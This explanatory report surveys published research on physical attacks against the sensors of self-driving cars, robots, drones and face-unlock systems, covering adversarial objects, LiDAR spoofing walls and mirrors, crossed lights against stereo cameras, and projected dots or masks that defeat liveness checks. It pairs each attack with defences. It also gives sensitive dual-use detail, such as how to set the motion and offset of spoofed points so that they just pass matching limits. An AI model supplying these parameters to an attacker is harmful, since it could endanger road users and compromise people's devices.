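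Both methods start with a mesh, a closed surface made of small flat faces. A simulated LiDAR calculates where each ray would hit the mesh, and the program runs the detector on the resulting points. It then calculates how moving each corner of the mesh would change the detector's confidence, moves the corners slightly and repeats. In outline, it looks for a mesh V that minimises

average over positions of s(V, position) + λ·R(V)

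Here, s is the confidence score of the object the attacker wants to hide, R measures how rough the surface is, and λ sets how much smoothness matters.

LiDAR-Adv tries many positions and orientations and keeps a shape that works on average across them, because each scan samples the surface in new places. On the Waymo roof LiDAR, a ridge 5 cm wide would catch about two columns of points at 10 m but sometimes none at 30 m. A shape tested at only one position may depend on details that the next scan misses.

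*Navigating Threats* describes an algorithm for attackers who don't have the detector's weights. It evolves the mesh based on how well the mesh avoids detection. The attacker needs access to a similar detector, but not to its inner workings.

Tu and colleagues placed their object on the roof of a car. The car's points remain in the scan, but the extra points change the pattern enough to lower the detector's confidence in the whole vehicle. Tu and colleagues wanted one shape that would work on many vehicles, and *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (2023) puts its success rate at 80%. They noted that something similar could happen without an attacker, since people carry furniture and sports equipment on their cars, and suggested adding such objects to the training data as a defence.

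The 80% comes from simulated objects. For the rooftop object, *Seeing is Deceiving* lists only a basic indoor test with a real LiDAR. The LiDAR-Adv team printed an object and drove past it in a car with a 64-beam Velodyne. Baidu's Apollo software missed the object in all 36 scans, but it also missed an ordinary box of similar size in 6 of 18 scans.

That is a real result on a moving car, but it covers only a few seconds of scans and one older detector. It also doesn't show what happens when a car drives towards the object and needs to stop. *OBJVanish* (2025) argues that earlier attacks of this kind rarely make an object disappear completely and are hard to carry out in the real world. It uses a program that generates 3D models from text to design objects that LiDAR detectors miss.

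### One object that fools a camera too

A solid object has an advantage over a laser in attacking cars that combine LiDAR and cameras, because its shape affects both the distances the LiDAR measures and the outline and shading in the camera image. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, used this effect to design a single object that neither sensor's detector would recognise. Such an object undermines sensor fusion, which usually relies on at least one sensor still working properly.

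The optimisation is harder than for LiDAR alone. Some detectors describe each grid cell by a property such as the number of points it contains. That number stays the same when a point moves within a cell and changes abruptly when the point crosses the edge, so there is no useful gradient. Cao, Wang and colleagues designed their method to deal with this and with similar difficulties in simulating the camera and the LiDAR.

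The researchers printed the object and recorded it with a real camera and LiDAR. They report that the attack worked from different positions and also worked against other fusion programs. *Seeing is Deceiving* lists this work as tested outdoors, but not on a real vehicle running a complete driving system. There is therefore better evidence that both detectors can miss the same printed object than that a robotaxi would hit it.

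### Ordinary objects in chosen places

An attacker who can't make a special shape can search for the positions where an ordinary object disturbs the detector most. Zhu and colleagues tested this in 2021, including outdoors with drones. According to *MirrorDrift* (2026), they showed that highly reflective objects can change the brightness and measured distance of returns enough to make a detector miss something.

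Lou and colleagues applied a similar idea to prediction in 2024. They placed objects around a parked car so that the detector would misjudge the car's position and the robotaxi would predict a movement that never happens. A steady drift of a few centimetres per scan in the detected position could be enough to make the car seem to pull out.

Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of sensor attacks, list braking, acceleration and a lane change as possible results of this type of attack. They note that it requires LiDAR to dominate the sensor fusion and that the outcome depends on the traffic scene. They rate the precision and continuity needed for the false position as only medium, so the detector does not have to make the same error in every scan. A parked car is a convenient target because the objects around it can stay in place while robotaxis pass.

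### Tape over the sensor window

Mirrors and roadside objects affect a car only while it passes them, whereas something attached to the sensor travels with the car. A group from Munich presented attacks of this kind on both LiDAR and cameras in *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, at VehicleSec, USENIX's vehicle security conference, in Baltimore in August 2026. The attacker puts a particular kind of tape over the sensor, according to Laskov (2026) in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*.

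The name suggests that the tape changes the apparent direction of objects. A LiDAR would be vulnerable to this because it takes the direction of each point from its own record of where it fired. If something on the window bends the light by an angle α on the way out and back, the measured distance barely changes, but the point moves sideways by about

distance × tan α

A 1° bend would shift an object's apparent position sideways by 17 cm at 10 m, 52 cm at 30 m and 87 cm at 50 m. If a car approached a stationary object at 15 m/s, this error would shrink by 70 cm in the 2.7 seconds it took to get from 50 m to 10 m away. The object would therefore seem to drift across the road at about 0.26 m/s. These figures are geometric calculations and not measurements of the Munich attack.

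Cameras have a similar weakness. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies physical imperfections such as scratches, which can affect every scene the camera records because they are on the lens. The paper notes that earlier researchers distorted a camera's image with stickers and extra optics.

The attacker needs physical access to the outside of the vehicle to apply the tape, but doesn't need access to its software or electronics. Laskov notes that the sensors can be reached from outside and that owners rarely check them for tape. Cleaning the sensor windows could remove the tape, and inspecting them could expose the attack. A roadside mirror leaves no evidence on the car.

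## Shifting a robot's estimate of its own position

False points can also mislead a machine about where it is. Many robots and self-driving cars locate themselves by scan matching, in which software rotates and shifts each new LiDAR scan until it lines up with a stored map or earlier scans. The best fit gives the machine's position and heading. When the software builds the map as it goes, engineers call this simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM).

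*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that a car only has to be 29 cm off course on a local road, or 74 cm on a motorway, to touch the lane line.

### How a few false points move the answer

If pᵢ is a point in the new scan and qᵢ is its partner in the map, the software looks for the rotation R and shift t that minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ·‖R·pᵢ + t − qᵢ‖²

where the weight wᵢ expresses how reliable the pair is. A common method, iterative closest point (ICP), pairs each scan point with the nearest map point, calculates the best R and t, moves the scan and repeats. It ignores pairs that are too far apart, so that passing cars don't distort the result.

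Suppose a robot is standing still, so the correct shift is zero. Eight points on the walls beside it match the map exactly, and an attacker adds two false points 50 cm to one side of their partners. Leaving out rotation, the software minimises

8·t² + 2·(t − 0.5)²

The minimum is at t = 0.1, so the robot's estimated position moves 10 cm sideways. When all points have equal weight, the error is the share of false points multiplied by their offset. False points 5 m away would shift the estimate ten times as far if the software counted them, but it would ignore them. The attacker therefore causes the largest error with an offset just below the distance at which the software starts ignoring points.

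A SLAM program measures each movement from the last estimated position, so ten such errors in a row would add up to 1 m in a second. But if the false points stay in one place, they soon match their own copies from the previous scan and no longer shift the estimate. To keep the error growing, the false points have to move another 50 cm with every scan.

### Why corridors are fragile

A scan of a smooth wall gives the robot's distance from the wall but not its position along it, because the scan fits equally well when slid along the wall. If a corridor scan has 100 points on the side walls and two on a door frame facing the robot, two false points 50 cm beyond the frame would shift the estimated position along the corridor by 2 × 50 / 4 = 25 cm. On a street with 40 points on parked cars, poles and building corners, two false points with the same offset would shift it by 2 × 50 / 42 = 2.4 cm.

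Laconte, Lisus and Barfoot (2023), in *Toward Certifying Maps for Safe Registration-based Localization Under Adverse Conditions*, calculated what share of a scan could be wrong in the most harmful way before the position error might exceed 20 cm. The share was about 20% on small built-up streets and 12% on a main road. It fell to 6.5% at a large crossroads, where few surfaces were close enough to help, and to 3.3% at the weakest spots in underground tunnels. These figures assume that the software ignores matched points more than 30 cm apart.

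### A false wall that stays at one distance

In SLAMSpoof, Nagata and colleagues looked for vulnerable places where most of the important points lie in one direction, because a single laser can alter only one sector of the scan, about 80° wide. In simulation, choosing the laser's position this way produced errors 12 to 15 times as large as placing it at random.

They then attacked a moving vehicle with a VLP-32c LiDAR from the roadside, using either a false wall or the rapid pulses that make real points disappear. The false wall caused errors of 2.8 to 4.8 m in three positioning programs, and the rapid pulses caused errors of 4.2 to 8.4 m. The wall had worked better in simulation, but the real laser could place it on only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 lines.

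The experiment favoured the attacker because Nagata and colleagues cut the LiDAR's range to 50 m, which left fewer landmarks, and because the programs used no other sensor. The researchers suggested adding an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and turning, as a defence.

### A false wall that moves

The fake wall in SLAMSpoof stayed at a fixed distance from the LiDAR, so it moved with the robot. When the robot moves at 1 m/s, the wall conflicts with the real surroundings by only 10 cm per scan. In built-up places, the many genuine points usually outweigh the fake ones.

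Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, changed both the movement and the shape of the wall. The new wall recedes from 1 m to 50 m over five seconds, then jumps back and starts again. At ten scans a second, it moves

(50 − 1) / 5 × 0.1 = 0.98 m per scan

which is just below a matching limit of 1 m. When the researchers halved the limit in a simulation, the most harmful speed also halved, from 9.8 to 4.9 m/s. They also replaced the curved wall with a flat or L-shaped one. Points on a curved wall pull the estimate in many directions, while those on a flat wall all pull the same way. The new shapes needed only about half as wide a sector.

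The researchers simulated 100 laser positions along each of three recorded routes and counted an attack as successful if the position error reached 3 m. The moving wall succeeded 87.2% of the time and the static one 22.8%. All three SLAM programs failed: KISS-ICP, which uses only LiDAR, and FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, which also use an inertial sensor. Adding an inertial sensor, as the 2025 paper suggested, is therefore not enough if the software simply blends the two sensors' data.

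They also tested the attack indoors with a real laser, a VLP-16 and an inertial sensor, in a space with plenty of landmarks. The success rate was nearly 100% for all three programs. Each rate comes from running the software 100 times on recorded data with different random starting values, not from 100 separate laser attacks. Nagata and colleagues didn't report each program's average error, so we know only that the errors were usually at least 3 m.

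Timing randomisation or pulse fingerprinting should prevent an attacker from drawing the moving wall.

### Attacks on protected LiDARs

Randomly placed false points can still cause some error in a robot's position estimate. Fukunaga and Sugawara (2024), in *Random Spoofing Attack against LiDAR-Based Scan Matching SLAM*, measured how many they could inject outdoors without synchronising with the LiDAR. Their fitted curve gives about 35 per scan at 10 m and 5 at 40 m. They then simulated a car that relied on LiDAR alone and placed the false points behind it, where object detectors would probably ignore them.

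The points mainly disturbed the car's estimated height and slope, because the sky has no landmarks and the software had removed the road surface. One second of attack tilted the map by 5°, which made a downhill road appear to go uphill. The tilt also caused small sideways errors, which grew to 5 m after the car drove 125 m.

A mirror gets around both protections. *MirrorDrift*, by the same group as the moving wall, describes a mirror that swings from side to side so that the reflected points keep moving. If it turns by an angle Δθ between scans, a reflected point at distance r moves by

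2·r·sin(Δθ)

At 7° a second, a point 20 m away moves 49 cm per scan, which is within the usual matching limits.

The researchers fitted an electric wheelchair with a Hesai AT128, a LiDAR with pulse fingerprinting, and drove it past a 1.6 m by 0.8 m mirror. Wind made the mirror's motor unreliable, so someone swung the mirror by hand, which still caused larger errors than the motor-driven mirror had in simulation. But most of the benefit of careful placement disappears when the mirror is more than 3 m from the route.

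| Attack in the real world | LiDAR | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| Static wall (SLAMSpoof) | VLP-32c | KISS-ICP 4.8 m, A-LOAM 4.1 m, hdl_localization 2.8 m |
| Rapid pulses (SLAMSpoof) | VLP-32c | KISS-ICP 8.4 m, A-LOAM 6.1 m, hdl_localization 4.2 m |
| Moving wall (D-SLAMSpoof) | VLP-16 | KISS-ICP, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM: at least 3 m in nearly all runs |
| Swinging mirror (MirrorDrift) | AT128 | KISS-ICP 6.0 m, FAST-LIO2 3.5 m, GLIM 4.8 m |

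### Taking landmarks away

In MirrorDrift's simulations, the mirror's reflections alone caused position errors of 2.2 to 3.3 m. Blocking real points alone caused errors of only 0.13 to 0.24 m, close to the error without a mirror, because most scans contain enough landmarks that losing a few has little effect.

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DisorientLiDAR*, tried to make removal more effective by hiding only the most important landmarks. They attacked three neural networks that match scans using a limited number of distinctive places. The attacker runs a copy of the network, finds the places with the highest scores and covers them with black cloth that absorbs over 95% of the LiDAR's infrared light.

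Lao and colleagues first added up to ten simulated cloths to recorded drives. GeoTransformer, the most robust of the networks, normally matched 94.4% of scan pairs to within 30 cm and half a degree, and still matched 78.9% under the strongest attack.

For the physical test, the researchers drove a vehicle with a VLP-16 along a road, covered the chosen landmarks and drove the route again. Hiding a single landmark raised GeoTransformer's error for one pair of scans from 0.13 m to 5.95 m. The network estimated almost no movement between the two scans, although the vehicle had moved. However, the researchers had chosen a vulnerable spot, and the test used no satellite or inertial data. An inertial sensor would easily have detected the movement.

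The effect was much smaller on Autoware, which doesn't use a neural network for positioning and also has satellite and inertial data. Deleting six regions at a crossroads caused an error of 0.28 m and then one of 0.5 m, which could put a car over the line on a local road. The position estimate gradually recovered after the vehicle left the area.

The cloth is visible to a camera, so software could look for dark objects where the LiDAR records nothing. Training GeoTransformer on 200 examples of scans with missing landmarks reduced its errors almost to their normal level.

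### Checking the position against inertial sensors

Nagata and colleagues' defence against the moving wall, ISD-SLAM, keeps the inertial data separate. It uses dead reckoning, which estimates the current position by adding up movements since a known starting point. Inertial sensors and wheel rotations provide these movements, and neither depends on the LiDAR. The program then calculates

D = w₁·(difference in direction) + w₂·(difference in speed)

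between the motion from scan matching and the motion from dead reckoning. If D passes a threshold, the program discards the LiDAR position and relies on dead reckoning. When the attack ends, it restarts SLAM and joins the new path to the old one.

In simulations on two routes that the researchers did not use for tuning, ISD-SLAM detected 97% of the errors it should have, and 4% of its alarms were false. It also prevented the sharp rise in error that the moving wall otherwise caused in FAST-LIO2. Nagata and colleagues plot the remaining drift but don't give a figure for it.

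Dead reckoning drifts, which limits how long the defence can work. Fukunaga and Sugawara cite an error of about 2 m in 30 seconds for a highly accurate inertial sensor. If the error grows with the square of time, as it does when the measured acceleration is off by a small constant amount, it reaches 29 cm after 11 seconds. Wheel sensors can extend that time, but an attacker who keeps the laser on the robot for long enough could still push a car out of its lane.

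Braking or turning during the attack could also cause problems, because ISD-SLAM assumes a constant velocity when it joins the two paths. The researchers note that the weights are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route.

A slow attack may be the most serious problem. In *Understanding the Mechanisms Behind NDT-Based Localization Vulnerabilities in Autonomous Driving*, Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) simulated a car running Autoware at a traffic light and moved the points of a nearby wall or pair of poles at 0.1 m/s. The car's estimated position shifted with the false points by more than 7 m in all four scenes, even though Autoware also used accurate inertial and speed data. In one rural scene, they moved only 6 of the 297 points that remained after the software thinned the scan.

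A drift of 0.1 m/s is close to the inertial sensor's average error of 2 m in 30 seconds, or 0.07 m/s, so a threshold low enough to detect it on a moving robot might cause frequent false alarms. On a stationary car, wheel sensors could reveal the drift, but only if the software checked whether their readings contradicted the estimated motion. Nagata and colleagues tested ISD-SLAM against their own fast-moving wall, not against a shift this slow.

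### Why a wrong position is hard to notice

A false vehicle in the LiDAR data conflicts with the camera image. But if a self-driving car misjudges its own position, its LiDAR and camera data can still match, because both sensors measure where objects are relative to the car. The data conflicts with the map instead, and maps often differ slightly from the street because of parked vehicles, building work or plant growth.

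Autoware rejects a position if the scan fits the map too poorly. In Tanaka and colleagues' tests without inertial and speed data, the error still reached 8.7 to 23.9 m before this check stopped it. The error can also outlast the attack, because each new search starts from the last estimated position. If that position is too far off, the software no longer finds the correct match.

An error in the car's estimated position also misplaces everything it looks up on the map, including lanes, stop lines and traffic lights. According to the Autoware Foundation's documentation, *autoware_traffic_light_map_based_detector* uses the map to calculate where traffic lights will appear in the camera image. Tang, Shen and Chen point out in *Fooling Perception via Location* that a wrong position makes such software search the wrong part of the image. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a sideways error of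 2 m shifts the expected position of a light 40 m away by 100 pixels, while a light 30 cm wide covers only 15 pixels at that distance.

Tanaka and colleagues also simulated how the car would drive through two turns. In a right turn, an error of 4.9 m led it into the opposite lane. In a left turn, an error of 6.4 m led it onto the pavement, where it detected guardrails and plants and stopped. In both turns, the car failed to stop at the traffic light's stop line because its estimated position was already past the line. Obstacle detection still worked because it relies on the current scan, but it couldn't show that the car was in the wrong lane.

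A sudden jump in its estimated position can disrupt a robot that builds its own map, even without a collision. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of LiDAR-based Localization and Mapping* (2024), the robot may stop altogether, or discard the map it has learned and start locating itself from scratch.

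## Misleading depth cameras on drones, robots and phones

Drones and small robots often measure distance with depth cameras instead of LiDAR. Some phones and door locks use them to tell a real face from a photograph. Stereo, structured-light and time-of-flight cameras each rely on a different assumption about light, so an attack on one kind usually doesn't work on the others.

### Two lights that look like one obstacle

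*DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2021) showed that two bright lights can make a stereo camera report an obstacle that isn't there. The attack exploits how the camera's software matches similar patches in the left and right images. The researchers placed two lights side by side and crossed their beams, so that the right-hand light shone mainly into the left lens and the left-hand light into the right lens. The brightest spot in each image then came from a different light, and the software matched the two spots as if they were one object.

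Suppose the camera has a focal length of 600 pixels and its lenses are 12 cm apart, while the lights are 4 m away and 1 m apart. The true disparity of each light is 600 × 0.12 / 4 = 18 pixels. Within each image, the lights are 600 × 1 / 4 = 150 pixels apart. The false pair therefore has a disparity of 168 pixels, and the software computes

Z = f·B/disparity = 600 × 0.12 / 168 = 0.43 m

In general, lights at a distance z with a gap d between them produce a false obstacle at z·B/(B + d).

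A second version of the attack uses lens flare. Light that bounces inside a lens leaves a faint green spot on the opposite side of the image. If the beams don't cross, the software can pair the two green spots. In the same example, this makes the false obstacle appear at 0.55 m. The lights don't have to be in view. The drone in the tests sees only 30° to either side, but at night the attack worked from about 45°.

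That drone was a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2. Zhou and colleagues also attacked two stereo cameras made for robots, the ZED and Intel's RealSense D415. The table shows the false distances that the drone reported across all the ways of aiming the lights. The researchers tried each way three times at each distance.

| Distance from lights to drone | False distance at night | False distance by day |
|---|---|---|
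| 2 m | 0.5 m | 0.5–1 m or 8 m |
| 4 m | 0.5–16 m | 0.5–11 m |
| 7 m | 1–16 m | 0.5–14.5 m |
| 10 m | 1.5–10.5 m | None |
| 13 m | 1.5–16 m | None |
| 15 m | 16 m | None |

The paper reports a range of up to 15 m at night, but the drone reacts only to obstacles within 6 m. At night, the attack could make a false obstacle appear that close from at most 13 m away. For daylight, the paper gives 8 m in one place and 7 m in another. The attacker also has less control over the false distance from farther away. Beyond 8 m at night, the attack worked only when both lights shone into both lenses, and the false distance could then be almost anything.

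The daytime tests took place at 4,000 lux, about a twenty-fifth of full sunlight. In brighter light, the camera shortens its exposure and the lights stand out less, so the attack can fail. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes DoubleStar as reliable only in low light.

#### What the drone did

With the lights 7 m away, the flying drone stopped and hovered, and it stayed there even when the pilot pushed the throttle forward, because it gives obstacle avoidance priority over the pilot. In a mode where the drone follows a person and steers around obstacles by itself, two strong torches made it drift off course, and moving the false obstacle from side to side made it shake.

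Zhou and colleagues suggest that a drone could hit a real obstacle if an attack made the obstacle seem farther away than it is, but they did not test this in their flights and report no crash. Their simulations of drone control fed false distances directly to the drone's software, so they left out the optics.

The drone flew at only 1 m/s, 2 to 3 m above the ground. At 10 m/s it would cover 7 m in 0.7 seconds, which leaves an attacker little time to aim. Snow, rain and a wind of about 32 km/h did not prevent the attack.

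The RealSense camera can project an infrared pattern to help it measure depth. The false obstacle appeared whether the pattern was on or off, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that their lights washed the pattern out. The result is only weak evidence about machines that combine cameras with LiDAR, and the researchers say the attack could fail on them.

Software could check the image for abnormally bright patches. Other remedies are weaker because a polarising film doesn't block the attacker's lights, and a lens hood blocks only light from outside the camera's view and narrows that view.

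### Stripes that match in the wrong place

An attacker can also cause misleading matches by changing the scene itself. A team led by Sara Rampazzi at the University of Florida, working with two Japanese universities, found that repeated patterns such as stripes make stereo software misjudge distance (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026).

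*DepthVanish* (2025), an earlier paper on patterned patches, expresses the problem as a formula. Let C(x, D) measure how badly pixel x in the left image matches the pixel D columns away in the right image. The software looks for the D with the lowest value. On a pattern that repeats every s pixels,

C(x, D) ≈ C(x, D + n·s)

for any whole number n. The correct match and one that is a whole stripe off look equally good.

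The width of the stripes determines the size of the error. If the pattern repeats every w metres on a surface at distance Z, it repeats every f·w/Z pixels in the image. The true disparity is f·B/Z, so a match that is off by n repeats gives

Z′ = Z·B / (B + n·w)

For example, suppose a camera's lenses are 30 cm apart and the back of a car 20 m away has a pattern that repeats every 10 cm. The car appears to be 15 m away if the software picks a disparity one repeat too large, and 30 m away if the disparity is one repeat too small. With n = 1, the formula is the same as for the two crossed lights, except that the width of the stripes replaces the gap between the lights.

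In a driving test, the Florida team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle appear close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The announcement doesn't specify the size of the errors, the names of the algorithms or whether the test car braked. It reports that the weakness appeared in several sensors, traditional algorithms and AI models. Rampazzi adds that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

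Results for small patterns are mixed. In *DepthVanish*, a stereo model still measured 7.1 m to a patch 7 m away when the researchers simply repeated a pattern inside it, perhaps because the model used the patch's surroundings to find the right match. The researchers then optimised the gaps between the repeated parts. But the Florida team reports that a small pattern can be enough if it is in the right place. The two groups may have used different models or patterns.

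#### Fixing the matching

One possible defence is to train stereo models on misleading patterns. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* describes a test of this with printable patches. The retrained models resisted the patterns they had seen, but new patterns designed against the retrained models still caused errors.

The Florida team changed the matching instead. For traditional algorithms, its software recognises a repeated pattern and avoids choosing the wrong depth. For AI systems, it modified the models to respond differently to such patterns. The team tested both changes in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors.

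#### Making an object look farther away

Overestimating a distance is usually more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose an obstacle always appears 1.5 times as far away as it is. The car in the earlier braking example, which needs 26 m to stop from 15 m/s, will begin to react about 17 m from the obstacle and hit it at about 10 m/s.

In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) designed surface textures that make an object merge with its background in the depth image. They report that the textures fooled stereo models.

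An attacker who can touch the camera may not need a pattern. In tests by He and colleagues, a scratch on one lens of a commercial stereo camera shifted the measured depth even though the other lens was clean. They tried three defences. Software that removes glare reduced the shift but could also erase real parts of the scene, and general image enhancement sometimes made the error worse. Retraining the depth model failed once they redesigned the scratch for the new model. They conclude that a defence probably has to inspect the lens, because the depth data alone may not reveal the damage.

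### A flat photograph with the depth of a face

Many face recognition systems compare only colour images, so a good photograph of the right person can match. To prevent this, some systems first run a liveness check, which uses a depth camera to confirm that the face isn't flat. In *DepthFake*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) got a printed photograph past this check on a structured-light camera.

Wu and colleagues used a neural network to estimate the shape of the victim's face from one photograph. They then projected their own infrared dots onto the print, each where it would have appeared on the real face.

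If a camera has a focal length of 600 pixels and is calibrated for a projector 5 cm away, a dot on a flat photograph at 50 cm has a disparity of 60 pixels. If the attacker's projector moves the dot to a disparity of 63.8 pixels, the camera computes a distance of 47 cm. Moving a few hundred dots this way would make the nose in the photograph appear to stick out by 3 cm.

The systems also check the colour image for signs of a printed photograph. To pass that check, Wu and colleagues added small white marks to the photograph, guided by the software's confidence scores. They tested liveness software from Tencent, Baidu and 3DiVi with an Orbbec Astra Pro camera.

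| Software | Depth check only | Depth and colour checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud | 73.3% | 55.5% |
| Baidu Cloud | 68.8% | 48.0% |
| 3DiVi | 96.0% | 68.5% |

The average is 79.4% for the depth check alone. For both checks together, the paper's abstract gives 59.4% and its results section gives 57.4%, which fits the table better. These percentages are shares of camera frames (1,000 for each of 50 people), so they don't show how many complete login attempts would succeed.

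Wu and colleagues also attacked a Baidu access-control device, a type used at airports, banks and metro stations in China. The attack passed in 61% of frames, with runs of at least six, so it might also fool a device that requires several good frames in a row. In separate tests of the three software systems, the face comparison that follows the liveness check accepted the photograph every time because it used only the colour image.

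The attacker has to work right next to the device. The attack succeeded about 70% of the time with the projector 4 cm to the side of the camera, but the rate fell to 30% beyond 6 cm. On the access-control device, the researchers also covered the built-in dot projector. An unattended door would therefore be a much easier target than a staffed airport gate.

They did not test any phone, or any liveness check that asks the user to blink or nod. They also note that the attack would need to be extended to work on a system that checks an infrared image instead of a colour one.

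The attacker needs to know the camera's dot pattern, and can learn it from another camera of the same model. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend that cameras vary the pattern at random, much as LiDARs vary their timing. Software could also check how much of the scene has depth readings, because the attacker's projector covers only a small area.

### Phones and masks

Apple's Face ID also uses structured light. Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone at less than one in a million, and says the system guards against masks as well as photographs. It also says each device projects its own random pattern. An attacker would then have to record the pattern from the victim's phone, which makes an attack like DepthFake harder but doesn't rule it out.

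The one-in-a-million figure applies to strangers with ordinary faces, not to someone who has built a copy of the owner's face. Tom's Hardware's *Face ID Spoofed With 3D Printed Mask Sourced From 2D Photos* reported an early case in which researchers fooled Face ID with such a copy, and contrasted Face ID with a Samsung system that an ordinary photograph could fool. One demonstration isn't enough to estimate how often a mask would work on a current iPhone.

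A larger test from August 2026 suggests that masks are a serious problem for some devices. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *UiAs*, made detailed masks of enrolled users and tried to unlock phones from three manufacturers and tablets from a fourth, with 30 attempts on each device. The masks succeeded in 37 to 83% of attempts, depending on the manufacturer, and in 64% on average. Flat images failed on every device. Chen and colleagues didn't name the manufacturers, so the results can't be applied to Face ID or any other named system.

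A mask has a real 3D shape, so face recognition can accept it even when the depth camera measures it accurately. Chen and colleagues instead send radio waves and sound at the face, because skin reflects them differently from resin, latex or silicone. Their system was correct in 93.25% of cases for people it hadn't seen before. That is about one mistake in 15, which is far too many for a phone that people unlock dozens of times a day, unless other checks catch most of the errors.

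A custom mask costs about $2,000, according to Chen and colleagues, but masks are getting easier to make because attackers can now work from photographs on social media instead of a 3D scan. *Fooling 3D Face Recognition with One Single 2D Image* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to recover a usable face shape from a single picture. The method repeatedly checks the target recognition system's output, so it doesn't need to reproduce the face exactly.

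### Interfering with time-of-flight cameras

A time-of-flight camera that measures phase cancels out steady light from another source, but not light modulated at the same frequency as its own.

Suppose a camera's light varies at 20 megahertz, so one full cycle of lag corresponds to 7.5 m of distance. Light from a second source varies at the same frequency and is as bright at the pixel as the real reflection, but lags a quarter of a cycle behind it. The pixel measures a lag halfway between the two, an eighth of a cycle too long, so the surface appears 94 cm too far away. If the two frequencies differ slightly, the measured lag keeps changing and a stationary surface appears to move.

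Cameras that combine two frequencies can make larger errors. In the earlier example, the camera measures a surface at 9 m as 1.5 m away at 20 megahertz and 3 m away at 25 megahertz. If interference shifts the second reading to 1.5 m, both readings fit a surface at 1.5 m, so a 1.5 m error in one reading makes the surface appear 7.5 m too close.

These examples are inferred from how the cameras work, not from experiments. Wu and colleagues' 2023 review of attacks on depth sensors discussed LiDARs and stereo cameras but no attack on a time-of-flight camera. The nine-LiDAR study included a closely related device, Intel's RealSense L515, which scans a laser across the scene to produce a depth image. The researchers added false points to its data, but timing randomisation stopped them from choosing where the points appeared.

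A camera that measures phase could use a similar defence by unpredictably changing the modulation of its light. An attacker's light would then no longer match the modulation and would largely cancel out, though a strong source could still add noise or saturate the pixels.

### Stopping, crashing and unlocking

Stopping is often the safest thing a drone can do when it detects an obstacle. DoubleStar exploits that response. In the tests, the pilot lost control of the drone, but the attack did not damage it. The result could be worse near trees or buildings if the drone moved sideways to avoid the false obstacle.

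A team from the University of California, Irvine, printed a pattern on an umbrella to mislead drones that follow a person, according to Centrum.cz's *Dron sám vletí do člověka, stačí mu ukázat potištěný deštník*. These drones judge distance by how large the person looks in an ordinary camera image. The pattern makes the software draw a smaller box around the person, so the drone overestimates the distance and flies closer, which can cause a crash.

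The DJI Neo crashed in 60% of test flights and the HoverAir X1 in 80%. Both normally follow from about 2 m away, which leaves little room for error. The larger DJI Mini 4 Pro never crashed, but it came close enough for the researchers to catch it in a net. They suggest adding a sensor that measures distance independently of the tracking camera, such as a depth camera. An attacker would then have to mislead both sensors.

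An attacker needs to fool face authentication only once to unlock a phone. A drone or car takes a new measurement many times a second, so a brief error may do no harm. Even on the most resistant devices that Chen and colleagues tested, 37% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, five independent attempts would give the attacker a 90% chance of getting in, though a mask that fails once may be more likely to fail again, which would lower that figure. The attack also needs a new mask for each victim and access to the victim's device, whereas a striped pattern on a parked car could mislead every vulnerable vehicle that passes.

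## Compromised sensors and the dispute over Chinese LiDAR

A LiDAR contains a small computer, whose software turns echoes into distances and sends them to the car in data packets. Anyone who controls that software, or the link that carries the packets, can change the point cloud without a laser or a mirror. The attacker could be a hacker who gets in over a wireless connection or tampers with a software update, or it could be the company that built the sensor. Politicians in the United States worry about the manufacturer because most of the world's LiDARs come from China.

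### What an attacker inside the sensor can do

The attacker in *What Would Trojans Do?* can read and change the packets of one LiDAR and nothing else. The title refers to hardware Trojans, hidden changes to a chip that stay dormant until something triggers them. The attacker knows the packet format and the sensor's data sheet, but not where the sensor is mounted, what other sensors the car has or what is on the road.

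Some of this can be worked out from the data. The lowest beams usually hit the road, so if a beam points down at an angle φ and measures a distance ρ, the sensor's height is

h = ρ·sin(φ)

A beam that points 25° down and measures 4.3 m puts the sensor 1.8 m above the road.

Each distance's position in a packet determines its direction, so the attacker can only move points along their rays, delete them, or fill in empty entries. The car can also run simple checks for too many points, too few points, packets that arrive at irregular intervals, and pulses whose second return is no farther away than the first. Hallyburton and colleagues designed their attacks to pass all four checks.

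Even so, this attacker can do things that a roadside laser can't. The laser has to stay aimed at a moving sensor, while altered software travels with the car, works in every direction and could reach thousands of cars through one malicious update. Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting don't prevent the attack, because it changes the data after the LiDAR has accepted the echo. Rapid laser pulses hide a pedestrian behind a patch of random points that software could detect, whereas an attacker inside the sensor can replace the pedestrian with plausible distances to the road and buildings behind. The attacker also has access to the same point cloud as the car and can wait for a dangerous moment.

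### Playing the road backwards

Hallyburton and colleagues tested five attacks. The first adds a false object, which stays 15 m ahead for 2.5 seconds so that the tracker accepts it. It then approaches to 1 m in 4.5 seconds, with an acceleration that grows at a constant rate:

j = 6·(1 − 15)/4.5³ = −0.92 m/s³

By the end it is closing at 9.3 m/s, which looks like an imminent collision.

Two other attacks remove a real object or move it along the line of sight, as in the frustum attack. In both, the attacker runs its own object detector. The detector was unreliable, but the attacker's program tracked objects and waited for a good target, which let it choose a real object at least 90% of the time. A LiDAR's processor might have too little computing power to run such a detector well.

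The last two attacks don't require the program to interpret the scene. It records a few seconds of data and plays it back with new timestamps, either forwards or in reverse. Forward replay starts with a sudden jump to an old scan, while reverse replay starts from the newest scan, so the change is smooth.

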